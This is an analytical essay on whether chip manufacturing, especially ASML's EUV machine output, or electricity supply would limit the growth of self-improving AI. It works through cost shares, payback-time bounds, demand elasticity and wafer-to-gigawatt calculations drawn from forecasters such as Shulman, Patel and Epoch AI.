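# Whether computing hardware or power generation would limit the growth of a self-improving AI

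## What it means for chips or power to limit an AI's growth

A self-improving AI is an AI system that does the research, now done by people, that leads to better AI systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a machine better than itself. He called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now covers any accelerating progress in AI that results from AI systems doing AI research.

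How much research such a system does depends on how many copies of it are running and how fast they run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the relation that recent models use: L = C × A, where L is the total research labour, C is the compute devoted to it and A is the efficiency of the software. Compute is the amount of calculation available to an AI, which depends on the number of chips running, their speed and the power to run them. If compute doubles and the software stays the same, twice as many copies can work at once. Anyone who wants faster progress therefore has a continuing reason to run more chips. Making those chips requires factories and running them requires power stations, both of which are harder to multiply than software.

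### How chips and electricity combine

A chip without electricity calculates nothing, and a power station without chips adds no compute. Running compute is the smaller of two quantities:

running compute = min (installed chips × speed per chip, available power × performance per watt)

Performance per watt is the number of operations a chip performs each second for each watt it draws. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (2026), a post by Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that a current server with eight AI chips performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts, which comes to 2.5 trillion operations a second per watt. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run about 83,000 of these servers. A firm with one gigawatt and 100,000 servers must leave about 17,000 switched off, so buying more servers would not help. If the firm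 had only 60,000 servers, they would draw 0.72 gigawatts, and it would have no use for a second power station.

Chips and power can replace each other to a small extent. Replacing old chips with new ones that have twice the performance per watt doubles the computation a fixed power supply can support, which partly makes up for a shortage of electricity. Spare electricity is less help to a firm short of chips, though it lets the firm keep inefficient old ones running. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is near zero, the scarcer input limits growth. The formula above uses an elasticity of exactly zero, which is close to accurate for a given model of chip.

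The industry often counts chips in gigawatts. A gigawatt of chips is the quantity of AI chips and supporting equipment that draws one billion watts when running. A headline about gigawatts may therefore be about a chip purchase rather than a new source of power.

### What people mean by a bottleneck

In the strict sense, a bottleneck is the input whose growth determines how fast the whole grows, so adding more of the other inputs gains little. In the debate about AI, people also use the word for the most expensive input or the one that arrives last, though these can be different inputs.

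Cost is the easiest measure to work out. Binder puts the capital cost of one server at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking, which comes to $85,000 a year over five years. Running 12 kilowatts around the clock costs about $8,400 a year, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware and buildings make up nine-tenths of the total, so electricity hardly matters by this measure. We can't tell from an input's share of the cost whether more of it is for sale. But because electricity's share is small, a buyer can afford to overpay for it, since tripling its price raises the total by only 18 per cent.

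Suppose the servers arrive a year after the order and the grid connection takes three years. Power then delays the project, even though it makes up less than a tenth of the cost. If the servers took three years and the grid connection took one, the servers would delay the project instead, even though the cost shares would be the same.

Prices give some evidence of this kind of shortage, because when nobody can get something in time, its price depends on its value to the buyer rather than the cost of making it. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years. Yet he had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that were already about two years old. He argued that with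 unlimited supplies of the newer, faster chips, the price of an hour on an H100 would have fallen to about a dollar. However, a long wait does not always produce a shortage, since buyers can order ahead. Patel said that a large part of Google's capital spending for 2026 went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

A resource can also be scarce today without being slow to multiply. In a hypothetical case, the existing chips can use only one gigawatt of power, but their number doubles every year. The available power is four gigawatts, but it doubles only every two years.

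| Year | Chips for (GW) | Power for (GW) | Running (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 32 |

Chips are the limit for the first four years, when three-quarters of the power supply, and later half, goes unused. After that, power is the limit permanently. As in much of the disagreement over AI, someone looking at year 1 and someone looking at year 10 would name different bottlenecks, and each would be right about the year they were looking at.

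### Doubling time and payback time

A quantity that grows steadily at rate g has a doubling time of 0.69/g, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At a rate of 0.5 per year, it doubles about every 17 months. For machines that build more machines, g has a simple upper limit.

In a stock of K identical machines, each machine makes y units of product a year, and building another uses up c units of that product, counting everything consumed along the way. The payback time, T = c / y, is how long a machine takes to produce enough to build another. If the owners put the entire output into new machines, the stock gains K × y / c, or K / T, machines a year, which is a growth rate of 1 / T. Since they cannot invest more than the entire output, the stock cannot grow faster than 1 / T or double in less than 0.69 × T.

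*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), a later post in Binder's series, illustrates this with a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days, so growth cannot exceed 0.1 per day and doubling takes at least seven days. Doubling can take less time than payback because new panels help make more panels before the original ones have generated the energy used to make them.

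Real systems grow more slowly than this ceiling because machines wear out, people consume some of the output, and new equipment takes time to start working. Delay matters more when growth is faster, because energy spent on a panel that starts work ten days later could have gone into equipment already compounding. In a system growing at rate g, a delay of d multiplies the effective energy needed to build a panel by e^(g × d). The highest possible growth rate therefore solves g × T × e^(g × d) = 1, where T is the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to build it. If T is ten days, a ten-day delay lowers the ceiling from 0.1 to 0.057 per day and raises the shortest doubling time from seven days to twelve.

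Ord distinguishes the doubling time in AI research from the generation time, which is the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. But if a pass can't be shorter than some minimum, growth can't be faster than if every pass took that minimum time. Training a model and building a factory both take time, so each sets such a minimum.

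The payback bound applies to a whole economy as well as to a single industry. Even if everything except electricity were free, an economy that needs electricity in proportion to its size could not grow faster than its electricity supply for long. *Part 4* proves the general case with a matrix that lists how much of every industry's output it takes to expand each industry by one unit. The maximum growth rate is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Setting entries to zero treats those inputs as free, which can only raise the calculated growth rate. If the only entry left is one industry's payback time, the calculated rate is one divided by that payback time.

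Binder calculated payback times from US input-output data for 2017, with robots and computers in place of workers. The payback time is 0.028 years (ten days) for compute and 0.082 years (about a month) for electricity, rising to 1.57 years if solar panels supply all the electricity. With solar power, the growth ceilings are 35.6 per year for compute and 0.64 per year for electricity. Compute, which takes nine-tenths of a data centre's budget, could therefore in principle grow at about 56 times the rate of the power supply.

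This payback time counts only how much of its own product an industry uses to expand. Making chips takes little computation, so compute has a short payback time however long a new chip plant takes to build. The ceilings are also not forecasts. Each industry depends on all the others, so the whole economy in the same calculation grows at no more than 1.15 per year, or 0.48 with solar power.

The time a chip takes to earn back its price indicates how strong demand for chips would be, not how quickly more could be made. In 80,000 Hours' June 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman compared a $30,000 chip with skilled workers paid $100 an hour. An AI doing equivalent work on that chip would earn back its price in 300 hours. Shulman said this assumed buyers could keep getting chips at such prices, which he expected a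 rapid expansion to raise.

### Two periods

Until about 2030, people and existing firms build the plants, so the pace depends mostly on orders, permits, trained staff and investors' willingness to take risks, rather than on the payback bound. Shulman observed that the leading chipmaker TSMC and its supplier ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, expand far more slowly than they physically could. New capacity is a risky investment because demand may not appear, and skilled workers take time to recruit and train.

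AI can also grow in this period by taking inputs from other uses. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time of publication, and suggested that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Once AI has taken all it can from other uses, its inputs can grow only as fast as the total supply.

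The later period begins when automated factories build more automated factories, causing an industrial explosion in which physical production grows at an accelerating rate. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Forethought expects this to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, since robots are harder to copy than software. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, producing a one-time increase in output of perhaps tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work. US manufacturing holds about twice as much physical capital as the value it adds in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought shortens this to about one year to allow for better management and round-the-clock operation. Binder also arrives at roughly a year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

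*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that today's economy could not switch to that pace at once because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal. Binder estimates that the change would take several years. A reader of the first post objected that advanced chip production would probably be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that he saw no chip bottleneck in growth with equipment chosen for fast expansion, as opposed to growth from the equipment that exists today, though he had not investigated this in detail. The reader still doubted that extra spending could make up for long lead times in so complex an industry. That doubt seems fair, because a single slow step may not show up in industry averages.

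### The three positions

Shulman argues that automated industry would multiply chips and robots until energy and other natural resources became the limit. Patel argues that chip manufacturing, especially ASML's machines, will be the tightest constraint by 2030, and that power in the United States will not be a serious problem. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose models Ord examines, argue that software improvements could drive very fast progress for a time even if the amount of compute barely grew.

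Patel is talking about this decade and Shulman mainly about an economy in which machines build machines, so both could be right. They would disagree only about whether automated industry could copy a chip plant as quickly as a power supply.

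## The case that power is the limit

In this argument, an AI that can do skilled work earns far more than its chips cost, so buyers respond to cheaper chips by buying many more. Every chip uses electricity for as long as it runs. As hardware prices fall, energy makes up a growing share of spending, until AI can expand only as fast as the power supply. Shulman thinks the eventual limits are mainly sunlight and the Earth's capacity to shed heat.

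There is good evidence that buyers want far more chips and that more chips will need more power. The evidence that spending shifts towards energy is much weaker, because that shift requires hardware to get cheaper per watt, which has hardly happened so far. Power could still become the limit without this shift, since a shortage depends on how fast supply can grow.

### How soon a chip earns back its price

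In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman used the example of Nvidia's H100, a $30,000 chip. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of running continuously. Over a year of 8,760 hours, it would do work worth $876,000.

Computation has become cheaper since then. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. It also estimates that Nvidia's newer GB300, which accounted for just over half of spending on AI chips at the end of that year, performs 2.33 times as much computation per dollar. A buyer at the start of 2026 could therefore get one H100's worth of computation for about $11,200, the price of 112 hours of work at $100 an hour.

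These prices are for bare chips. Binder gives the full cost of an eight-chip server as $425,000, or about $53,000 a chip. If each chip did the work of only one person, it would still earn that back in 531 hours, or 22 days.

All three results depend on one chip being able to do one skilled person's work. Shulman thinks it could because an H100 performs roughly as many operations a second as a human brain. The chip has much less memory than a brain, so he imagines perhaps a thousand chips sharing one large model and running it on thousands of tasks at once, which averages about one worker per chip. Nobody knows whether the brain comparison is right, and today's AI earns far less than $100 an hour per chip. In March 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would need four more gigawatts to serve another $60 billion of annual revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt.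 If eight chips draw 12 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs about 667,000 chips, so each would bring in about $22,500 a year, or $2.57 an hour. At that rate the $53,000 takes 2.4 years to recover, before any other expenses. That is still a good investment, but recovering the money in a few weeks would require a future AI that can take over whole jobs.

### Why cheaper chips raise total spending

The $100 wage would also fall in a large expansion. Shulman expects the supply of mental work to grow by a factor of millions while energy grows by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so the price of an hour of a lawyer's work would fall sharply relative to the price of a piece of toast. The demand argument depends on how fast the value of computation falls as more of it becomes available.

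According to Shulman, doubling the amount of compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, or 15 per cent. If revenue grows as Q^0.2, where Q is the quantity of compute, then the price of a calculation moves as Q^(−0.8), so selling twice as much compute meant cutting its price by 43 per cent. Read as a demand curve, this gives a price elasticity of 1.25, meaning that purchases rise by about 1.25 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price. Because the elasticity is above one, buyers spend more in total when the price falls, but only slightly more.

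He expects the one-fifth to rise to one or more as AI learns to do everything people do. When computers did only a few tasks, such as arithmetic, the world did not need a billion times more arithmetic while everything else stayed the same. But adding workers who can do any job makes the whole economy larger. Japan, for example, has many more people than Singapore and a much larger economy, although both are rich. If computation could replace people at any job, doubling it would roughly double the revenue, and sellers would not need to lower its price to find buyers.

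Recent purchases are consistent with strong demand. Quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computation bought each quarter rose about fortyfold. Lower prices cannot explain all of that, because the models also became more useful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Buyers put the savings into more capable AI, and much of the progress on such tests came from models that cost more to run.

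Patel makes a similar point about old chips: he thinks an H100 is worth more now than three years ago. GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model when he spoke, is cheaper to run than GPT-4, so an H100 produces more output with it, and the output is better. He estimated the possible market for GPT-4's output at between a few billion dollars and tens of billions, and for GPT-5.4's at probably more than $100 billion. Nvidia's management also said, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and that customers were fully using even chips from two generations back. Nvidia has an interest in making demand look strong, but the high prices in Patel's H100 contracts support the claim.

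### From more chips to more power

Chips account for less than half of a data centre's electricity use. To estimate total demand, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Patel adds only 20 to 30 per cent, but he starts from the power that whole servers draw, so the two figures do not conflict. According to S&P Global, Nvidia's new Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as its predecessor, Blackwell. With Epoch's multiplier, each Rubin needs about 5.75 kilowatts on site, so one gigawatt supports about 174,000 of them.

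Total power use equals total computation divided by performance per watt, so a chip that draws more power can still lower total consumption if it does the work of several old ones. Suppose a new generation of chips halves both the hardware cost and the energy needed for each calculation. If the price elasticity of demand for computation is 1.25, buyers want 2.4 times as much computation and use 19 per cent more power. If it is 2, they want four times as much and use twice the power. If it is below one, their power use falls.

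Better efficiency alone has a much weaker effect on demand. If performance per watt doubles but hardware costs the same per calculation, the total cost falls by no more than 5 per cent, because electricity makes up less than a tenth of it. At an elasticity of 1.25, buyers want only 6 or 7 per cent more computation, and their power use falls by nearly half. Demand for power therefore grows mainly because hardware gets cheaper and AI becomes more valuable. An efficiency gain goes straight into extra computation only when a buyer already has more work than it has the power to run.

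So far, AI's demand for power has grown faster than its hardware's efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, while the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Running all the AI chips that the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. If that figure doubled every year, it would pass ten trillion watts, Shulman's round number for all human energy use, in 2034.

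That projection requires as much growth in chips as in power, because a 300-fold increase in the power that AI chips draw means a 300-fold increase in the chips themselves, measured in gigawatts. Exponential growth in demand would strain both supplies, so it does not by itself show whether power or chips would run short first.

### When energy takes a larger share of the cost

The claim that spending will shift from hardware to energy is easy to get wrong, because cheaper computation does not necessarily produce the shift. Let h be the yearly cost of hardware for each watt it draws, with the price of chips, servers and buildings spread over their working lives. Let e be the yearly cost of supplying that watt with electricity. Then:

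energy's share of cost = e / (h + e)

The formula does not include the number of calculations. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same price and the same power, each calculation needs half as much hardware and half as much electricity, so energy's share of the cost stays the same. That share rises only if hardware gets cheaper per watt or electricity gets more expensive.

The price of hardware per watt equals performance per watt divided by performance per dollar. If performance per dollar grows at rate a and performance per watt at rate b, the hardware price per watt changes at rate b − a. If the electricity price and the equipment's working life stay constant, energy's share of the cost therefore rises only when a is greater than b, meaning that the price per calculation falls faster than the energy per calculation. If the electricity price grows at rate p, the condition becomes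 a + p > b.

In Patel's interview, his host, Dwarkesh Patel, put the cost of renting one gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, and the guest used roughly $10 billion. Both meant a gigawatt drawn by the servers. With 25 per cent added for cooling and losses, the site draws 1.25 gigawatts, or 10.95 billion kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. At the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Binder assumes, the electricity bill is $876 million, which is 8.8 per cent of a $10 billion rent and 6.7 per cent of a $13 billion one.

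Two other estimates give nearly the same result. Patel said that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, so power is about 7 per cent of the original cost. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt "AI factory" probably costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion to $12 billion a year, to which the same electricity bill adds 7 or 8 per cent.

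For electricity to reach half the total cost in the $10 billion case, the other $9.1 billion would have to fall by 90 per cent, to match the $876 million spent on electricity. In the $13 billion case, the other costs would have to fall by 93 per cent. These costs include buildings, networking, maintenance and the landlord's profit as well as chips, so a collapse in chip prices alone would not be enough.

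The next table starts with computation that costs $100 at the $10 billion rent and shows how different improvements change the split.

| Improvement | Hardware and other costs | Electricity | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $91.24 | $8.76 | 9% |
| Performance per dollar and per watt both double | $45.62 | $4.38 | 9% |
| Only performance per dollar doubles | $45.62 | $8.76 | 16% |
| Only performance per watt doubles | $91.24 | $4.38 | 5% |

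### What the measured trends show

Epoch AI's most recent estimate is that performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, averaged over all the chips that people bought. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the growth in performance per watt at 40 per cent a year. The condition holds narrowly, because together the two rates imply that hardware gets only about 6 per cent cheaper per watt each year. At that pace, energy would take about 38 years to make up half the cost.

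Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and performance per watt every 3.0 years. Those are gains of 39 and 26 per cent a year, so the condition holds there too. But when Epoch AI introduced its database of AI hardware, it reported that leading chips became only 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, energy's share would then shrink.

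| Series | Performance per dollar, yearly | Performance per watt, yearly | Hardware price per watt, yearly | Time for energy to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought 2023–2025 | +49% | +40% | −6% | 38 years |
| Same, low end of the estimate | +36% | +40% | +3% | Never |
| Same, high end of the estimate | +66% | +40% | −16% | 14 years |
| Older study of AI chips | +39% | +26% | −9% | 24 years |
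| Leading chips in the database | +30% | +40% | +8% | Never |
| Hypothetical end to efficiency gains | +49% | 0% | −33% | 6 years |

The times in the last column start from the $10 billion rent and assume that all other costs fall along with chip prices. They are most useful for showing how sensitive the result is, since a change of a few percentage points in either trend can change the answer from a few decades to never.

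The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In its work on leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-chip server by eight, whereas the 49 per cent estimate uses the price of the chip alone and gives more weight to chips on which buyers spent more. The choice of years also matters, because performance per dollar grew by just 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Energy's share would therefore appear to be falling fast in data from the early period alone, but rising in data from the later one.

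Data on whole machines avoid the need to match two separate trends. Among the leading AI supercomputers up to March 2025, hardware cost grew about 1.9-fold a year and power needs 2.0-fold. The hardware cost per watt therefore fell by about 5 per cent a year, close to the 6 per cent above. S&P Global reports that Nvidia promises a tenfold gain in performance per watt from Rubin and says the cost of each token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, could fall tenfold. If both turned out to be true, hardware and energy costs would fall at the same rate.

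The case for a later shift is stronger, because chips may approach physical limits on efficiency while automated factories keep making them cheaper. If efficiency stopped improving and price continued on its current trend, energy would reach half the cost in about six years, as the table's last row shows.

Chip prices also include large profits that competition could reduce. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the GB300. Much of the gap may exist because Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. If every buyer could get chips near the cost of production, hardware might become substantially cheaper per watt without new technology.

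Using equipment for longer would also raise energy's share of the total cost. Equipment that costs $55 per watt comes to $11 a year over five years but $5.50 over ten, so keeping it for ten would raise energy's share from about 7 per cent to 14. Owners have a reason to keep chips longer if new models improve more slowly or are too scarce to replace the old ones.

### Does a small share of the cost mean that power cannot be the limit?

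In online discussions of AI hardware in the early 2020s, before the current boom, some participants argued that energy already constrained chip design, because a processor can use only as much power as its cooling system can remove as heat. They expected the cost of computation to follow its energy use more closely as chip progress slowed and hardware kept its value for longer. Critics replied that electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so designers could use more energy whenever that made chips faster or cheaper to manufacture. On this view, AI developers also had no need to match the brain's energy efficiency.

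One calculation from those discussions shows how much the answer depended on the price of the chip. An AI agent drawing one kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year in power and cooling. Renting the hardware to run it would cost about $5,000 a year in total with consumer-grade chips and about $20,000 with data-centre chips. Power and cooling would therefore be 40 per cent of the cost with consumer-grade chips and 10 per cent with data-centre chips, even though the agent would use the same amount of electricity.

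The critics' figure still holds for data centres in 2026, as the worked example shows. It is good evidence against the claim that electricity bills already make AI too expensive to expand. But it does not show that enough power will be available, because electricity's share of costs does not measure how quickly supply can grow.

Power's small share of the cost can even make a shortage harder to resolve, because a higher price does little to discourage buyers. Power accounts for about 10 cents of the hourly cost of Patel's H100. At the $2.40 rent that some AI companies have paid, the owner could pay eleven times as much for electricity and still break even. If suppliers could not deliver more power in time, its price would have to rise enormously before AI companies stopped trying to buy it. Before it rose that far, many of them would probably be waiting for a connection at close to the old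 price.

A power shortage may also push down energy's share of costs. According to AlphaStreet, Nvidia told investors that its GB300 systems would produce ten times as many tokens per watt as the H100's generation, and that this would translate into revenue because data centres were "power limited". Suppose an operator has one gigawatt, earns $15 billion a year from it and spends $10 billion a year, including electricity. If a new chip doubles the output per watt and the price of output stays the same, revenue rises to $30 billion. The operator could then pay up to $15 billion a year more for hardware and be no worse off. At that price, the electricity bill would still be $876 million, but its share of total costs would fall to 3.5 per cent. The chip maker would collect the extra revenue, and anyone judging by cost shares would think that power mattered less than before.

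None of this proves that power will run short, because buyers who can afford expensive electricity can also pay for expensive ways of generating it. Patel compares efficient gas plants at about $1,500 per kilowatt with alternatives that cost as much as $3,500. For a data centre that needs 1.25 gigawatts, the more expensive option adds $2.5 billion, or 4 to 5 per cent of the $50 billion to $60 billion that Huang gives for the whole project. Patel can therefore accept nearly all of the demand argument and still expect the United States to find the power. He and those who fear a shortage disagree about how much generating equipment manufacturers and builders can supply.

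High demand would also pay for a rapid expansion of chip production. Shulman notes that TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To cover the full value of that equipment from one year's sales, on top of its existing revenue, TSMC would need to charge about 2.4 times as much. If the price of a finished $30,000 chip rose by the same factor, it would be about $73,000, which the chip would still earn back in a month at $100 an hour. The value of AI labour therefore justifies paying far more for both chips and electricity, and power becomes the limit only if chipmakers can use that money to expand faster than power suppliers can.

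## The case that chip fabrication is the limit

Patel thinks data centres and gas turbines are simple compared with the plants that make chips, and that by 2028 or 2029 AI's growth will depend on how many EUV machines ASML can deliver. These machines print chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells them. He calculates that the world's EUV machines in 2030 could make enough chips for about 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year.

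The 200-gigawatt figure is ten times the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. AI computing can grow quickly for several years as machines that now make chips for phones and PCs switch to making AI chips. After that, it can grow only as fast as the machines increase in number or improve, and 100 new machines a year would add 14 per cent to a stock of 700. The 200-gigawatt figure could easily be wrong by half in either direction, mostly because it is uncertain how fast the machines run and how much of their time would go to AI chips.

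### How an advanced chip is made

Chip factories, called fabs, make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Each wafer holds many copies of one design. The fab adds and removes thin layers of material in thousands of steps to build the transistors and the wires between them. Lithography determines where each feature goes. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. Later steps etch or fill the wafer according to that pattern.

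In one pass, a lithography machine exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, moves to the next one, and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer. According to Patel, a wafer on the 3-nanometre process needs about 70 passes, each with its own mask. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part.) About 20 of the passes require EUV. The others use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and print coarser patterns. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres, or the wires in one layer will miss the contacts in the next.

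An AI processor also needs a lot of fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, stacked beside the processor. Patel estimates that one stack in Nvidia's Rubin moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would move at most 0.13. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. But *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times for the version Rubin uses.

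Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. Packaging limited AI chip production a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making the wafers, and suppliers expanded it faster. Chiam and colleagues say the constraint is now easing, partly because firms such as Amkor and Intel can do some of the work that TSMC used to do itself.

### From wafers to gigawatts

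Patel starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (mainly processors) | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | } 0.9 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | } together |
| Total | 231,000 | 2.0 million |

The 1.1 million passes come from multiplying 55,000 wafers by 20 passes each. Patel gives only a rounded total of 2 million, which leaves 0.9 million for the other wafers, or about five passes each. Memory needs far fewer passes per wafer than processors do, but it needs so many wafers that it takes nearly half of the machines' time.

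Patel then assumes that an EUV machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which comes to about 591,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines when he spoke in March 2026. He expected ASML to add 70 that year and 80 the next, with output rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030. The stock would then reach about 700, and 700 divided by 3.5 is 200 gigawatts a year. The whole calculation fits in one line:

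new gigawatts a year = machines × passes per machine a year × AI's share of machine time / passes per gigawatt

Patel set AI's share at 100 per cent, though he said phones and PCs would get some of the capacity. He also ignored improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple. The 200 gigawatts is a limit on new chips each year, so the total running could grow well past it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of that yearly limit.

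Other figures from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, allow a rough check on the 55,000 wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 437,000 smartphone wafers on the 3 nm process to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubins, or about 6.4 Rubins per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would yield about 352,000 Rubins, and the gigawatt would supply each with about 2.8 kilowatts. The chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, which leaves about half a kilowatt for its share of the server's other parts. That seems reasonable.

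Epoch AI's multiplier for the other equipment on site gave a much lower figure, about 174,000 Rubins per gigawatt. If that were right, a gigawatt would need only half as many wafers and the ceiling would double. Patel counts only the power that the servers draw, which explains only part of the gap. The multiplier may also be too high for a chip that draws as much power as Rubin.

SemiAnalysis sells the industry data on fabs, data centres and chipmaking equipment, so it has better information than most outsiders but also a reason to present supply chains as critical and hard to understand. Patel's wafer counts come from that work. The check above uses numbers from the same firm, so it shows that the counts are consistent but not that they are correct. The machine count is much easier to test because ASML publishes its production plans.

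### What ASML plans to build

ASML has raised its plans twice since Patel's interview. In April, ASML (2026) expected to produce at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, if customers wanted them. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65, planned to add 30 per cent in 2027, and was considering another 30 per cent in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025.

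| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | at least 60 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | at least 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | not given | not given | about 110, if ASML goes ahead |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | not given | not given |

Patel was slightly too optimistic about 2026, but ASML may now reach his 2030 level two years early. In its October results, ASML said even the new plans would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and it was looking for ways to exceed the second increase. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML has not committed to the 2028 expansion, but the change in its plans within a few months is strong evidence that Patel's "very aggressive" case was not the physical maximum.

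Even so, the effect on Patel's ceiling is small. If ASML made 110 machines a year from 2028 on, chipmakers would have about 755 by the end of 2030. If it kept increasing output by 30 per cent a year, they would have about 860, which is less than a quarter more than he assumed. Most of the extra machines would arrive late in the decade, when several hundred would already be working.

Faster growth in ASML's output would matter much more after 2030. If ASML delivered a constant 110 machines a year, the stock would grow by about 15 per cent in 2031. If its output were still rising by 30 per cent a year, it would deliver about 240 machines that year and the stock would grow by 28 per cent.

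A machine delivered in late 2030 would also add little to chip production that year. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then reassembles and retests it. Patel says this takes many months. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 would lower his total from 700 to about 600.

### How far the ceiling moves

The table changes one assumption at a time. Patel's own inputs give 207 gigawatts before he rounds the number of machines.

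| Assumption | New capacity in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs, unrounded | 207 |
| Only machines delivered by the end of 2029 count | 177 |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 223 |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year until 2030 | 254 |
| AI gets 86% of machine time | 178 |
| AI gets 60% of machine time | 124 |
| Machines process 85 wafers an hour | 235 |
| Machines process 108 wafers an hour | 298 |
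| Machines process 230 wafers an hour | 635 |
| Each gigawatt needs a fifth fewer passes | 259 |

The two values for AI's share come from TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 per cent of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027. AI's share of all EUV time is probably lower, because EUV machines also make memory and other processors, and Patel says consumer devices still use more than half of the world's memory. But high prices are already pushing phone makers to cut production. A share of 86 per cent in 2030 seems possible if AI companies keep outbidding other buyers, but 100 per cent does not.

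Speed is the most uncertain input. ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. The 700 machines almost certainly don't all run that fast, because ASML rates its machines at a fairly low dose of light, while many production layers need more and therefore take longer. A fair number of the machines in use are also older, slower models. If all 700 did run at 230 wafers an hour, they could supply 635 gigawatts a year, and EUV would hardly be a constraint this decade. Nobody outside the industry can easily tell whether the true average is 75 or 100, and an average of 100 would raise the ceiling by a third.

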